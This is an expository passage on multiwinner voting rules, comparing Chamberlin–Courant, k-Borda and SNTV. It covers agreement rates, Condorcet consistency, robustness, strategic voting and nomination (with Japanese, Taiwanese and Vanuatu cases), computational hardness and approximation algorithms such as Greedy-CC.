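Alphabetical tie-breaking inflates the distances for approval-based CC. For four to six seats, its distance from k-Borda averages 0.714, the same as a random committee's. Its overall average of 0.600 therefore implies about 0.49 for one to three seats, close to the distance between k-Borda and SNTV. The variant with better tie-breaking is 0.310 from k-Borda and 0.451 from SNTV.

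### How often ℓ1-CC agrees with the other two

Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi (2020), in *On some k-scoring rules for committee elections*, compare ℓ1-CC with k-Borda and SNTV, which they call k-Plurality. They calculate how often two rules elect the same committee in a very large electorate.

Diss and colleagues use the impartial anonymous culture, a probability model in which every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. With two candidates, a 90–10 split is as likely as a 50–50 split. If each voter instead chose a ranking at random, a large electorate would almost always split nearly evenly. The model is a convenient benchmark and does not describe any actual electorate. They obtained exact results for most cases with three or four candidates. For five and six candidates, they simulated a million elections with 100,000 voters each.

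| Seats, six candidates | ℓ1-CC and SNTV | ℓ1-CC and k-Borda | SNTV and k-Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 100% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 38.7% | 47.1% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 32.8% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 32.3% | 30.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 45.9% | 45.9% |

ℓ1-CC starts out identical to k-Borda and ends up identical to SNTV. With five seats, only one candidate loses. That candidate's supporters get their second choice instead of their first, which costs one point each, and nobody else is affected. ℓ1-CC therefore leaves out the candidate with the fewest first places, and so does SNTV. With fewer seats, some voters lose both their first and second choices, and the lower positions matter more.

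The rules agree more often when there are fewer candidates. With four candidates and two seats, ℓ1-CC elects the same committee as SNTV in 72% of elections and the same one as k-Borda in 57%. Two rules that differ on even one seat count as disagreeing.

Small electorates produce more ties. Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi (2018), in *The Chamberlin-Courant Rule and the k-Scoring Rules*, find that with 11 voters, four candidates and two seats, ℓ1-CC and SNTV have the same single winning committee in 54% of elections, but in 71%, every committee that wins under SNTV also wins under ℓ1-CC. The two rules would therefore agree about as often in a department with 11 voters as in a large electorate, provided the department broke ties in the same way under both.

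### How often each rule elects the Condorcet committee

Under the same model, Diss and colleagues also report how likely each rule is to elect the Condorcet committee when one exists. The figures for k-Borda and SNTV come from an earlier study by Diss and Doghmi.

| Seats, six candidates | k-Borda | SNTV | ℓ1-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 52.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 36.4% | 51.8% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 33.8% | 37.6% |
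| 4 | 83.7% | 33.2% | 35.7% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

ℓ1-CC usually does elect the Condorcet winner, if there is one, but it often gives the other seats to candidates whom a majority would reject. With three seats, it elects the Condorcet winner in 92% of the elections that have one, against 88% for SNTV and 99.9% for k-Borda. It also elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head vote in 9% of the elections that have such a candidate. The figure is 14% for SNTV and 0.03% for k-Borda.

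Averaged over the five committee sizes, k-Borda elected the Condorcet committee 83% of the time, ℓ1-CC 51% and SNTV 40%. In Caiata and colleagues' results for six candidates, at least 94% of the elections had a Condorcet committee. Their violation rates imply that k-Borda elected it about 88% of the time and SNTV 41% to 44%, close to the figures above despite the different models. Approval-based CC elected it only 24% to 28% of the time, about half as often as ℓ1-CC does here, which is another reason not to apply the study's results for approval-based CC to ℓ1-CC.

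### Why scoring rules must sometimes miss it

No choice of points can make a scoring rule elect the Condorcet committee every time. Suppose nine voters fill one seat.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

Candidate a beats both b and c by five votes to four, so {a} is the Condorcet committee. But b has four first places to a's three and three second places to a's four, and both have two last places. Since a first place never earns fewer points than a second, a's score cannot exceed b's. k-Borda and ℓ1-CC elect b by 11 points to 10, and SNTV elects b by four votes to three.

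Six of the nine ballots cause this. Two rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Each candidate appears equally often in each position, so these ballots add the same number of points to every score. But four of the six rank a above b. Without the six ballots, b beats a by two votes to one, and with them a beats b by five to four. Ballots of this kind can reverse a majority without changing the difference in scores.

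The example extends to k seats if every voter ranks the same k − 1 additional candidates, in the same order, above a, b and c. The Condorcet committee then consists of those candidates and a, but k-Borda gives the last seat to b. SNTV and ℓ1-CC produce ties, so neither uniquely selects the Condorcet committee.

SNTV and ℓ1-CC fail to elect the Condorcet committee far more often than k-Borda because they can elect a candidate who has devoted supporters but whom most voters dislike. In a 22-voter example from Diss and colleagues, with candidates a, b, c and d and two seats, eight voters rank a first and the other fourteen rank a last. The Condorcet committee is {b, c}, but SNTV elects the other two candidates, {a, d}. ℓ1-CC elects {a, b} and gives {b, c} the lowest score of all six pairs, because {b, c} leaves the supporters of a and d without their first choice.

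For ℓ1-CC, the conflict is especially clear when candidates are on a line from left to right and preferences are single-peaked. If the number of voters is odd, a Condorcet committee of every size exists, and Calver and colleagues show that the members of each are always neighbours on the line. Their example has 61 voters, two seats and candidates a, b, c, d and e from left to right.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
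|---|---|
| 20 | b, a, c, d, e |
| 10 | c, b, a, d, e |
| 11 | c, d, e, b, a |
| 20 | d, e, c, b, a |

k-Borda elects the Condorcet committee, {c, d}, which leaves the 20 voters in the first row with no member they rank above third. ℓ1-CC elects {b, d}, which gives every voter a first or second choice and scores 223 points against 204 for {c, d}. Two-thirds of the voters prefer c to b and two-thirds prefer c to d, but only the 21 voters who rank c first prefer c to both b and d.

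## Small changes in ballots, strategic voting and nomination

The comparisons so far take the ballots and the list of candidates as given. But a voter may put two candidates in the wrong order by mistake or misreport her ranking on purpose, and a party can choose how many candidates to run.

### One swap on one ballot

In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) studied how much a committee can change if one voter swaps two adjacent candidates in her ranking. A rule's robustness level is the largest number of members that one such swap can replace. If several committees tie after the swap, the comparison uses the one that shares the most members with the old committee. The level is 1 for SNTV and k-Borda, and k for ℓ1-CC.

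Under SNTV and k-Borda, a swap can raise only one candidate's score and lower only one other's. The remaining candidates stay in the same order, so at most one seat changes hands. Under ℓ1-CC, the whole committee can change. This is Bredereck and colleagues' construction for three seats, with the points each voter gives her representative:

| Ranking | {x, b₁, b₂} | {y, a₁, a₂} |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | 5 | 4 |
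| a₁, x, a₂, b₁, b₂, y | 4 | 5 |
| a₂, x, a₁, b₁, b₂, y | 4 | 5 |
| b₁, y, a₁, a₂, b₂, x | 5 | 4 |
| b₂, y, a₁, a₂, b₁, x | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 22 |

The committee {x, b₁, b₂} is the only winner. If the first voter swaps x and y, the totals become 22 and 23, and {y, a₁, a₂} is the only winner. Candidate x is the second choice of the two voters who favour a₁ and a₂, so once x has a seat, the other seats are more useful to the supporters of b₁ and b₂. If y has a seat instead, the other seats are more useful to the supporters of a₁ and a₂. On the same ballots, k-Borda elects {x, a₁, a₂} before the swap and {y, a₁, a₂} after it.

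Voters lose very little when one swap replaces the whole committee. The swap changes any committee's ℓ1-CC score by at most one point, so the old committee is always within two points of the new winner. An airline choosing films, for example, could show either set. The change matters more to the candidates. Bredereck and colleagues give the example of an agency that funds research projects, where one expert's slip could make every successful applicant lose the grant.

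They think that such instability is probably unavoidable in rules designed for diversity or proportionality. STV also has level k. They also prove that if a rule has level 1 and the score of any committee is easy to calculate, a winning committee can be found quickly. The method starts with an election in which all voters agree, so that a winning committee is obvious, and turns it into the real election one swap at a time, in at most n · m(m − 1)/2 swaps. After each swap, some winning committee differs from the previous one by at most one member, so there are only k(m − k) replacements to check. ℓ1-CC is hard to compute, so it almost certainly could not have had level 1.

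Some rules are easy to compute and still unstable, so the reverse does not hold. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) shows that when one voter adds, removes or moves a single approval, the whole committee can change under approval-based CC and under its greedy version, which is fast to compute. Intermediate levels are also possible. If k-Borda fills half of the seats and ℓ1-CC then chooses the best way to complete the committee, the level is roughly k/2.

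The level measures how much can change in the worst case. To see how easily results change in practice, Bredereck and colleagues made random swaps in elections with 50 voters, ten candidates and three seats. The ballots came from four sources: completely random rankings, random variations on one central ranking, variations on two central rankings, and real rankings of sushi. For each source and rule, they ran 200 elections and kept swapping until the result changed or they reached 1,000 swaps. On average, it took more swaps to change the result under k-Borda than under ℓ1-CC, SNTV or STV. Five seats gave similar results.

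SNTV is fragile here despite its level of 1. With 50 voters and ten candidates, the average candidate has five first places, so a single vote often separates the last winner from the first loser. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) found a similar difference in single-winner elections, where the Borda winner usually survived more random swaps than the plurality winner. Under Borda, a random swap is usually about as likely to gain a candidate a point as to lose them one, so the changes tend to cancel out. A plurality winner has many first places to lose and may have few second places that a swap could turn into first places.

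### How many candidates to run under SNTV

Suppose 100 voters fill three seats. Party P has 60 supporters and party Q has 40, and each party's votes split evenly among its candidates. Q runs two candidates, who get 20 votes each. If P runs four, they get 15 each, so Q wins two seats and P only one. If P runs two, they get 30 each and both win. If P runs three, all five candidates tie at 20, and P wins one, two or three seats depending on the tie-break.

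If P runs two candidates, both win however many Q runs, because each gets more than n/(k + 1) votes, here 25, which guarantees a seat. The smaller party can also gain by limiting how many candidates it runs. In the earlier 60/40 election, each party ran five candidates for five seats, and P won them all. If Q had run only two, they would have had 20 votes each, against 12 for each of P's, and both would have won.

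Gary Cox showed in 1991 that if all parties run the right number of candidates and divide their votes evenly, SNTV gives the same result as the d'Hondt method, which many countries use with party lists. That method divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the largest results. In the three-seat example, the three largest results are 60, 40 and 30, so P gets two seats and Q gets one. A party has to predict its vote, keep surplus candidates off the ballot and tell its supporters whom to vote for to achieve this under SNTV.

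### SNTV in Japan, Taiwan and Vanuatu

Japan elects part of its upper house by SNTV. *Running Multiple Candidates, Dividing the Vote Under the Single Nontransferable Vote System* (Fujimura, 2017) describes three ways in which the country's two main parties, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ), lost seats that their votes could have won.

| District | Seats | Votes for the party's candidates | Votes for the last winner | Seats won | Seats possible |
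|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1998 | 4 | LDP: 620,536 and 449,304 | 716,656 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo, 2001 | 4 | LDP: 1,407,437 | 630,196 | 1 | 2 |
| Chiba, 2010 | 3 | DPJ: 535,632 and 463,648 | 476,259 | 1 | 2 |

In 1998, the LDP ran too many candidates in Tokyo, where its two losers together had more votes than any winner. In 2001 it ran too few, since two candidates with about 703,700 votes each would both have won. In Chiba, the DPJ ran the right number, but its second candidate missed a seat by 12,611 votes while its first had votes to spare. These calculations assume that voters would follow the party, but Fujimura points out that a candidate who withdraws may take personal supporters with her.

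The LDP ran too many candidates in four of the 23 SNTV districts in 1998, then overcorrected in 2001 and ran too few in five of 20. It chose the right number everywhere in the next three elections, but in 2013 it ran too few in seven of 16 districts. One reason for caution is that a local branch with one fairly safe seat risks losing it by running a second candidate, even though the national leadership needs to win two seats in several districts to get a majority.

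Parties therefore need a reliable way to divide their supporters, and one way is by area. Fujimura found that the parties were more likely to run two candidates where their votes were concentrated in particular municipalities, so that each candidate could have a home area. In a district where a party had run one candidate at the previous election and could not have won a second seat, an increase of one standard deviation in geographical concentration raised the estimated probability of running two candidates from 3.4% to 16.3%.

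Errors were more common in Taiwan, which elected most of its legislature by SNTV through the 2004 election. *SNTV的政黨失誤類型之探討、測量與運用* (Wang 2008), a Chinese-language study of party errors under SNTV, examined the five elections from 1992 to 2004. A party made an error if it won fewer seats than it could have by dividing the same votes evenly among the best number of candidates. In districts with at least two seats, the Kuomintang (KMT) made an error in 58% of its contests and the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in 46%.

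| Error | KMT: times made | KMT: seats lost | DPP: times made | DPP: seats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many candidates | 28 | 39 | 12 | 16 |
| Too few candidates | 9 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Votes unevenly divided | 26 | 29 | 25 | 32 |
| Too few candidates and votes unevenly divided | 6 | 12 | 6 | 14 |

Large districts were much harder to manage. In three-seat districts, the KMT made an error in 13% of contests and the DPP in none. In districts with eleven or more seats, both parties made an error every time.

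Even so, both parties usually won a larger share of the seats than of the votes. In 2001, the DPP won 41.1% of the district seats with 33.8% of the vote. Wang's explanation is that small parties and independents behave like one large, badly organised party that runs far too many candidates and so loses seats to the large parties. The difficulty of nomination under SNTV therefore helps the best-organised parties, which are not necessarily the small ones.

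Vanuatu has used SNTV since 1975, and the system was still in force in January 2025 (International IDEA, *Electoral system for national legislature*). Its elections show how few votes a winner may need in a crowded field. In January 2016, 265 candidates competed for 52 seats, and 60% of the winners received less than 10% of the vote (International IDEA, *60 per cent of MPs elected with less than 10 per cent*, 2016). In a seven-seat constituency, a candidate needs more than 12.5% of the votes to be certain of a seat, but a much smaller share can be enough if the other votes are split among many candidates.

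The Department of Pacific Affairs (DPA, 2020) at the Australian National University links SNTV to Vanuatu's many parties and fragmented politics. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, describes incentives that could produce this fragmentation. A candidate with a loyal core of voters has little reason to appeal to anyone else, and candidates of the same party compete for the same votes. The Taiwanese results suggest that strong party organisation can counteract these incentives, so SNTV is unlikely to be the only cause.

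### Burying and cloning under k-Borda

Under k-Borda, a voter can help her favourites by ranking their strongest rival lower than she really would. This is called burying. Lieberman and Jones give an example with two seats and four voters, whose sincere rankings are

- a, b, c, d, e
- a, c, e, d, b
- b, a, c, d, e
- c, b, e, a, d.

Candidate a has 12 points, c has 11 and b has 10, so {a, c} wins. If the first voter swaps c and e and reports a, b, e, d, c, then c drops to 9 points and {a, b} wins. The voter gets her two favourites, and e still has too few points to win a seat.

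Burying becomes dangerous when many voters do it. Suppose there are again two seats, and three voters have the sincere rankings a, b, c, t; b, c, a, t; and c, a, b, t. Each voter moves t to second place to protect her favourite from both rivals. Now t has 6 points and the others have 4 each, so t is certain of a seat although every voter sincerely ranks t last.

Parties can also influence the result by adding similar candidates, often called clones. In the twelve-voter election, k-Borda elected {a, c}, with 26 points for a, 20 for c and 17 for b. Suppose b's party adds a candidate b′, whom every voter ranks just below b. Then b gains one point from each of the twelve voters, for a total of 29. But c gains a point only from the eight voters who rank c above b′, for a total of 28, so b takes c's seat.

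With six clones, each ranked just below the last on every ballot, b has 89 points and the first clone has 77, ahead of a with 74. The party wins both seats, although only four of the twelve voters rank any of its candidates first. Under SNTV, these clones would have no effect, since b would still be first on the same four ballots. But if those four voters split their first places evenly between b and b′, b would lose the seat to d.

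### Hiding a second choice under ℓ1-CC

ℓ1-CC elected {a, d} in the twelve-voter election. It left out b because b's four supporters rank a second and so count as well represented by a. They can get b elected by hiding how much they like a. If they report b, c, a, d instead of b, a, c, d, they contribute only one point each to {a, d}, and its total falls from 32 to 28. The committee {a, b} keeps its 30 points and wins, ahead of {a, c} with 29. The four voters now have both of their true favourites on the committee. Three of them would be enough.

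This is a form of free riding. The five voters who rank a first are enough to win a a seat, so b's supporters can use their ballots to influence the other seat. The same false ballots would not change the result under k-Borda, which would still elect {a, c}, or under SNTV, which counts only first places.

The three supporters of d may respond, since electing {a, b} gives them only their third choice. If they rank c above d, {a, c} wins with 32 points against 30 for {a, b}. They then get their second choice, and b's supporters end up no better off than if everyone had voted sincerely. To choose the best ballot, each group needs to know roughly how the others will vote, which is more realistic in a small department than in a national election.

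ℓ1-CC is also open to cloning, but only to a limited extent. If b′ stands just below b on every ballot, b's supporters rank a third instead of second, so leaving out b costs more. With five candidates, {a, b} scores 42 points and {a, d} scores 40, so b wins a seat. But further clones of this kind cannot win a second seat for b's party, because every voter prefers b to the clones and a clone would therefore represent nobody.

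### Strategic axioms and incomplete ballots

Lieberman and Jones turn such strategies into axioms. They test STV, its variant Meek STV, Bloc, k-Borda, ℓ1-CC and Monroe's rule. For the three rules that use Borda points, they test both the pessimistic model, which gives unranked candidates 0 points, and the optimistic one, which gives them points as if they were ranked next.

Four of the axioms concern the lower part of a ballot. Later-no-harm requires that changes below a candidate never make that candidate lose a seat, and later-no-help requires that they never make the candidate win one. Each comes in two versions, one for adding candidates to the end of a ballot ("append") and one for changing the order of those already there ("reorder").

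The fifth axiom, no skipped payment, requires that if a voter's ballot counts towards one member, it also counts towards every member she ranks higher. The sixth, called favourite betrayal, requires that no voter can gain by swapping her favourite with another candidate. The supporters of d made this kind of swap when they moved c above d.

| Axiom | SNTV | k-Borda and ℓ1-CC, pessimistic | k-Borda and ℓ1-CC, optimistic |
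|---|---|---|---|
| Append later-no-harm | yes | no | yes |
| Reorder later-no-harm | yes | no | no |
| Append later-no-help | yes | yes | no |
| Reorder later-no-help | yes | no | no |
| No skipped payment | yes | yes | yes |
| Favourite betrayal | no | no | no |

The paper does not cover SNTV, but the results in that column follow from its definition. Only a voter's first choice counts, so the rankings below it do not affect the result. SNTV fails the last axiom because a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning can do better by voting for a candidate who does. All the rules in the paper fail it too. Lieberman and Jones had expected this, since nearly all single-winner rules fail it. The result also fits the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that if at least three candidates can win, every single-winner rule except dictatorship is open to some form of strategic voting.

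SNTV's good results therefore don't mean that its voters can simply be honest. The axioms also don't cover nomination or the division of votes among a party's candidates, which cause most of the problems under SNTV. Similarly, ℓ1-CC satisfies the "no skipped payment" axiom because each voter counts only towards her favourite committee member. But b's supporters could still free ride on a's supporters, because their false ballot changed which committee won. Monroe's rule fails all six axioms.

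With incomplete ballots, the scoring model determines which strategy works. Suppose a pessimistic ℓ1-CC election has 16 voters, four candidates and two seats. Five voters list only a, four list only b, six list only c, and one lists d and then b. The committee {a, c} wins with 33 points, against 32 for {b, c}. If one of a's supporters adds her honest second choice, b, then {b, c} gains 2 points and wins. She would do better to list only a, so that a keeps the seat.

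The optimistic model has the opposite problem, because a voter can gain by ranking candidates about whom she may have no opinion. In a k-Borda election with five candidates and two seats, suppose one voter lists only a and b, in that order. The other three rank a, b, e, d, c; b, e, a, d, c; and e, c, b, d, a. Each candidate the first voter leaves out gets 2 points from her, so e beats a by 11 to 10 and {b, e} wins. If she instead ranks all five as a, b, c, d, e, then e gets no points from her and falls to 9, so {a, b} wins.

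The third model, which scores unranked candidates halfway between the other two, has weaker forms of both problems under k-Borda. Ranking another candidate raises that candidate's score and lowers the scores of those still unranked.

Lieberman and Jones suggest choosing between the optimistic and pessimistic models according to who is voting. The optimistic model suits experts who shortlist candidates for an award, because they can rank all the candidates and doing so should not hurt their favourites. The pessimistic model is better for an election where many voters know only a few of the candidates. Their honest ballots will often be short, and the optimistic model would give them a reason to add false rankings.

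Lieberman and Jones's results are theoretical, and they did not test them on real or simulated ballots. In every example of successful strategic voting in the paper, the voter gains whether she compares committees by their best members or by total Borda points. These examples prove that a strategy can work, but not how often it would work or backfire in actual elections, which they leave to future research.

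## Computing the Chamberlin–Courant committee

Finding the winning committee under SNTV or k-Borda takes only adding and sorting. With 200 voters and 200 candidates, k-Borda adds up 40,000 numbers, sorts the 200 totals and takes the top k. ℓ1-CC scores whole committees, and 200 candidates can form about 1.6 × 10²⁷ committees of 20. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need about 50 billion years. There are better methods than scoring every committee, but nobody has found one that is fast in every election.

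### Why the problem is NP-hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in polynomial time. One such question is whether some committee of k has a total dissatisfaction of at most R, since a proposed committee is easy to score. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but the question is open.

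Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar proved that the Chamberlin–Courant rule and Monroe's rule are hard to compute with approval ballots, according to Betzler and colleagues. Lu and Boutilier proved hardness for ℓ1-CC, and Betzler and colleagues proved it for ℓmin-CC and for Monroe's rule with Borda points.

The hardness proof for ℓ1-CC starts from hitting set, an NP-hard problem. There are m people and n clubs, and we want to choose k people who include at least one member of every club. Each person becomes a candidate, and each club becomes a voter who ranks the club's members first. Each voter then ranks nm dummy candidates of her own, followed by all the other candidates.

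If k people cover all the clubs, electing them gives every voter one of her top m candidates, so total dissatisfaction is below nm. If no k people cover all the clubs, every committee leaves some voter with a representative she ranks below her dummies, and her dissatisfaction alone exceeds nm. Electing a dummy doesn't help, because it benefits only one voter, and she prefers the members of her club. A fast algorithm for ℓ1-CC would therefore solve the club problem too.

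The committee is still easy to compute when there are few voters. If eight voters fill three seats, there are at most 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to split the voters into three groups. A computer can find the best candidate for each group in every split, even with hundreds of candidates.

A small number of seats helps less. Checking all committees takes time roughly proportional to mᵏ, so each extra seat can multiply the work by almost m. Betzler and colleagues show that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of seats, which suggests that no algorithm can confine the effect of k to a separate factor that doesn't depend on m. One reason they give for believing this is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*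 (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Lower bounds on running time that assume the hypothesis have lost their support, but the NP-hardness proofs never used it and still hold.

### The integer program

For elections of moderate size, one can state the problem as an integer program and give it to general-purpose software. Potthoff and Brams wrote such programs for the rule in 1998, and Elkind and colleagues used a version by Lu and Boutilier in their map experiments. One formulation has two kinds of variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The variable x_c is 1 if candidate c is on the committee, and y_{v,j} is 1 if voter v's representative is the candidate she ranks in position j. The program maximises

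Σᵥ Σⱼ (m − j) · y_{v,j}

under three constraints:

- Σ_c x_c = k. The committee has exactly k members.
- Σⱼ y_{v,j} = 1 for every voter v. Each voter has exactly one representative.
- y_{v,j} ≤ x_c for every voter v and position j, where c is the candidate whom v ranks in position j. Only committee members can represent voters.

The program needs no constraint to make each voter's representative her favourite member, because any other choice would lower the total. With 200 voters and 200 candidates, it has 40,200 variables. Elkind and colleagues solved 10,000 elections of this size for each of four distributions, but because the problem is NP-hard, other elections may take far longer.

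### Voters along one dimension

If preferences are single-peaked, as in Black's argument about the centrist, Betzler and colleagues can find the best committee in polynomial time. Their algorithm builds committees from left to right. Number the candidates c₁ to cₘ in that order, and let z(i, j) be the lowest total dissatisfaction of any j-member committee whose rightmost member is cᵢ. For one member, z(i, 1) is the total when cᵢ represents everyone. For more members,

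z(i, j) = min over h < i of [z(h, j − 1) − d(h, i)],

where d(h, i) is the total number of places gained by the voters who prefer cᵢ to cₕ when cᵢ replaces cₕ as their representative.

This works because the gain from adding a new rightmost member cᵢ depends only on the previous rightmost member, cₕ. If a voter prefers cᵢ to cₕ, single-peakedness implies that she ranks cₕ above everyone further left. So cₕ was her representative before cᵢ was added, and the algorithm can compute the gain without tracking the other members.

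In the earlier five-voter election, with candidates p, q, r, s and t from left to right, a committee of q alone has a total dissatisfaction of 8. Adding s gives the moderate-right voter a representative ranked three places higher and the far-right voter one ranked two places higher. This reduces the total to 3, the lowest for any pair. Adding t as a third member lowers the total by one whether the first two members are {q, s} or {p, s}.

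The running time is proportional to nm², which is about eight million steps for 200 voters and 200 candidates. The method works for any measure of dissatisfaction that never decreases down a voter's ranking. For Monroe's rule, by contrast, Betzler and colleagues prove that some such measures keep the problem NP-hard even with single-peaked preferences, but leave the case of Borda points open.

Skowron and colleagues mention a second easy case, single-crossing preferences, which is the subject of *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (2013). Preferences are single-crossing if we can line up the voters so that, for any two candidates, all the voters who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other. Each committee member then represents a consecutive block of voters, so an algorithm can work through the line from one end to the other.

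Much of this advantage disappears in two dimensions. Sonar, Suri and Xue (2022) prove in *Multiwinner Elections under Minimax Chamberlin-Courant Rule in Euclidean Space* that ℓmin-CC, which is easy when voters and candidates are points on a line, is NP-hard when they are points on a plane.

### Greedy-CC and its guarantee

Lu and Boutilier proposed a fast approximation called Greedy-CC. It starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the ℓ1-CC score most. In the twelve-voter election it picks candidate a for 26 points and then d for 6 more, and so finds the true ℓ1-CC committee. To choose 20 of 200 candidates, it scores fewer than 4,000 possible additions.

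Greedy-CC always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score. The proof relies on submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that a candidate never adds more points to a larger committee than to a smaller one contained in it. This holds because each voter's representative in the larger committee is already at least as good as their representative in the smaller one.

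Let OPT be the best committee's score and S the current score. Adding all k members of the best committee to the current one would bring the score to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least OPT − S, so one of them must gain at least (OPT − S)/k. Greedy-CC picks a candidate who gains at least as much, and so closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most

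(1 − 1/k)ᵏ · OPT ≤ OPT/e.

This guarantee is weak on its own. With 200 candidates, a committee with 63% of the maximum score gives voters representatives they rank about 74th on average, even if another committee could have given every voter their first choice.

### Algorithm P and stronger guarantees

For m candidates and k seats, Skowron and colleagues' Algorithm P first fixes a threshold x = m · w(k)/k, where w(k) satisfies w(k) · e^w(k) = k. With 200 candidates and 20 seats, x is about 22. The algorithm elects the candidate whom the most voters rank in their top x, sets those voters aside, and repeats until the committee is full. It then assigns each remaining voter to their favourite committee member.

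None of the remaining voters has an elected candidate in her top x, or she would already have been set aside. Their top x places therefore contain only unelected candidates, and at least one of those candidates is in the top x of a share x/m = w(k)/k of them. Each step removes at least that share, so after k steps the share of all voters who remain is at most

(1 − w(k)/k)ᵏ ≤ e^(−w(k)) = w(k)/k.

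Every other voter is represented by one of her top x candidates. The share of these voters times their guaranteed satisfaction is at least (1 − w(k)/k)² of the maximum, and therefore at least 1 − 2w(k)/k of it.

This guarantee approaches 100% as k grows, which yields a polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning that for any target below 100%, some polynomial-time algorithm reaches it. If the committee is large enough, Algorithm P reaches the target. Otherwise k is below a fixed limit, and checking all committees takes polynomial time. The scheme is mainly of theoretical interest, because we calculate that the limit for a 90% target is about 60 seats, and checking every committee of 59 is infeasible.

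Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021) prove in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* that the average position of voters' representatives under Greedy-CC is at most 2(m + 1)/(k + 1). With m = 200 candidates and k = 20 seats, this bound is about 19, while the earlier guarantee was about 74. The new bound is nearly exact, since the average is 1.962 times (m + 1)/(k + 1) in one constructed election.

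A committee drawn at random has an expected average position of exactly (m + 1)/(k + 1), half the bound for Greedy-CC. The Banzhaf algorithm guarantees an average position no worse than this. Like Greedy-CC, it adds one member at a time, but it picks the candidate who would give the best expected result if the remaining seats were filled at random. Some candidate is always at least as good as the average, so the expected result never gets worse.

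| Guaranteed share of the best score | 5 seats | 20 seats | 100 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-CC, from diminishing returns (1 − 1/e) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Algorithm P | 47% | 78% | 93% |
| Greedy-CC, from Munagala and colleagues | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| Banzhaf algorithm | 83% | 95% | 99% |

Munagala and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than the Banzhaf algorithm's 1 − 1/(k + 1), unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly and without error.

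Skowron and colleagues report that their best algorithms reached at least 90% of the optimal score on real and artificial ballots, and usually more. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a random committee of 20 from 200 candidates gets about 96% of the maximum score on average. Dissatisfaction, which measures how many places each voter's representative ranks below their favourite, is a stricter test. With 200 candidates, if the best committee's average dissatisfaction is one place, a committee with 95% of its score has an average of about eleven.

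Skowron and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep total dissatisfaction within any fixed multiple of the minimum. The club election suggests why. If each voter's list of dummies is long enough, leaving a club uncovered raises total dissatisfaction above any chosen multiple of the minimum, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would have to find the cover.

### Greedy-CC as a rule of its own

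Skowron and colleagues describe a problem with using approximate results in real elections, where a commission might announce one committee and a losing party might then find a better one. They suggest two remedies. The commission could publish the ballots and accept better committees until a deadline, or the law could name the algorithm, which would then become the voting rule.

If the law specifies Greedy-CC as the voting rule, the candidate with the highest Borda score always wins a seat. Greedy-CC is also committee monotone, but it lacks three properties that ℓ1-CC has: the consensus committee property, candidate monotonicity and consistency. In the earlier counterexamples, all three failures occur because Greedy-CC gives the first seat to the candidate with the highest Borda score.

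The loss of the consensus committee property can be costly, as in this example of ours with two seats.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | a, p, q, c, r, s, b |
| 10 | b, s, c, r, q, p, a |

ℓ1-CC elects {a, b} and gives every voter her favourite, for 120 points. Greedy-CC starts with c, who has 70 points against 60 for a and b. It then adds a, who gains 30 points, while b would gain only 20. The committee {a, c} scores 100, and the second group gets only its third choice. With a third seat, Greedy-CC adds b, and c then represents nobody but keeps the seat.

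Greedy-CC elects a candidate partly because of voters whom that candidate will not end up representing, which Elkind and colleagues call a major deficiency. The same feature makes the rule committee monotone.

The Banzhaf algorithm avoids this mistake because it takes the second seat into account from the start. With that seat filled at random, starting with a or b gives an expected average position of 2.25, against 2.75 for c, so the algorithm picks one of the two favourites and then the other. With only one seat it would elect c, so it is not committee monotone. Munagala and colleagues prove that in some elections every committee-monotone method exceeds the random benchmark by at least 1.5% for at least one committee size.

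### The approximations on a map

Elkind and colleagues also ran the approximations in their map experiments. They added their own method, RangingCC, which runs Algorithm P with every threshold from 1 up to the usual x and keeps the committee with the highest ℓ1-CC score. The table shows the variance in the number of winners per quadrant, where lower values mean more balanced committees.

| Method | Even spread over the square | Four clusters |
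|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-CC | 0.765 | 0.826 |
| RangingCC | 0.907 | 0.959 |
| Greedy-CC | 1.019 | 1.132 |
| Algorithm P | 2.551 | 2.381 |

Algorithm P did worst, although its guarantee was usually better than the one then known for Greedy-CC. It first picks the candidate whom the most voters rank in their top x, much as Bloc favors candidates whom many voters rank in their top k. In the combined pictures, its winners partly resemble Bloc's. Elkind and colleagues advise against using Algorithm P.

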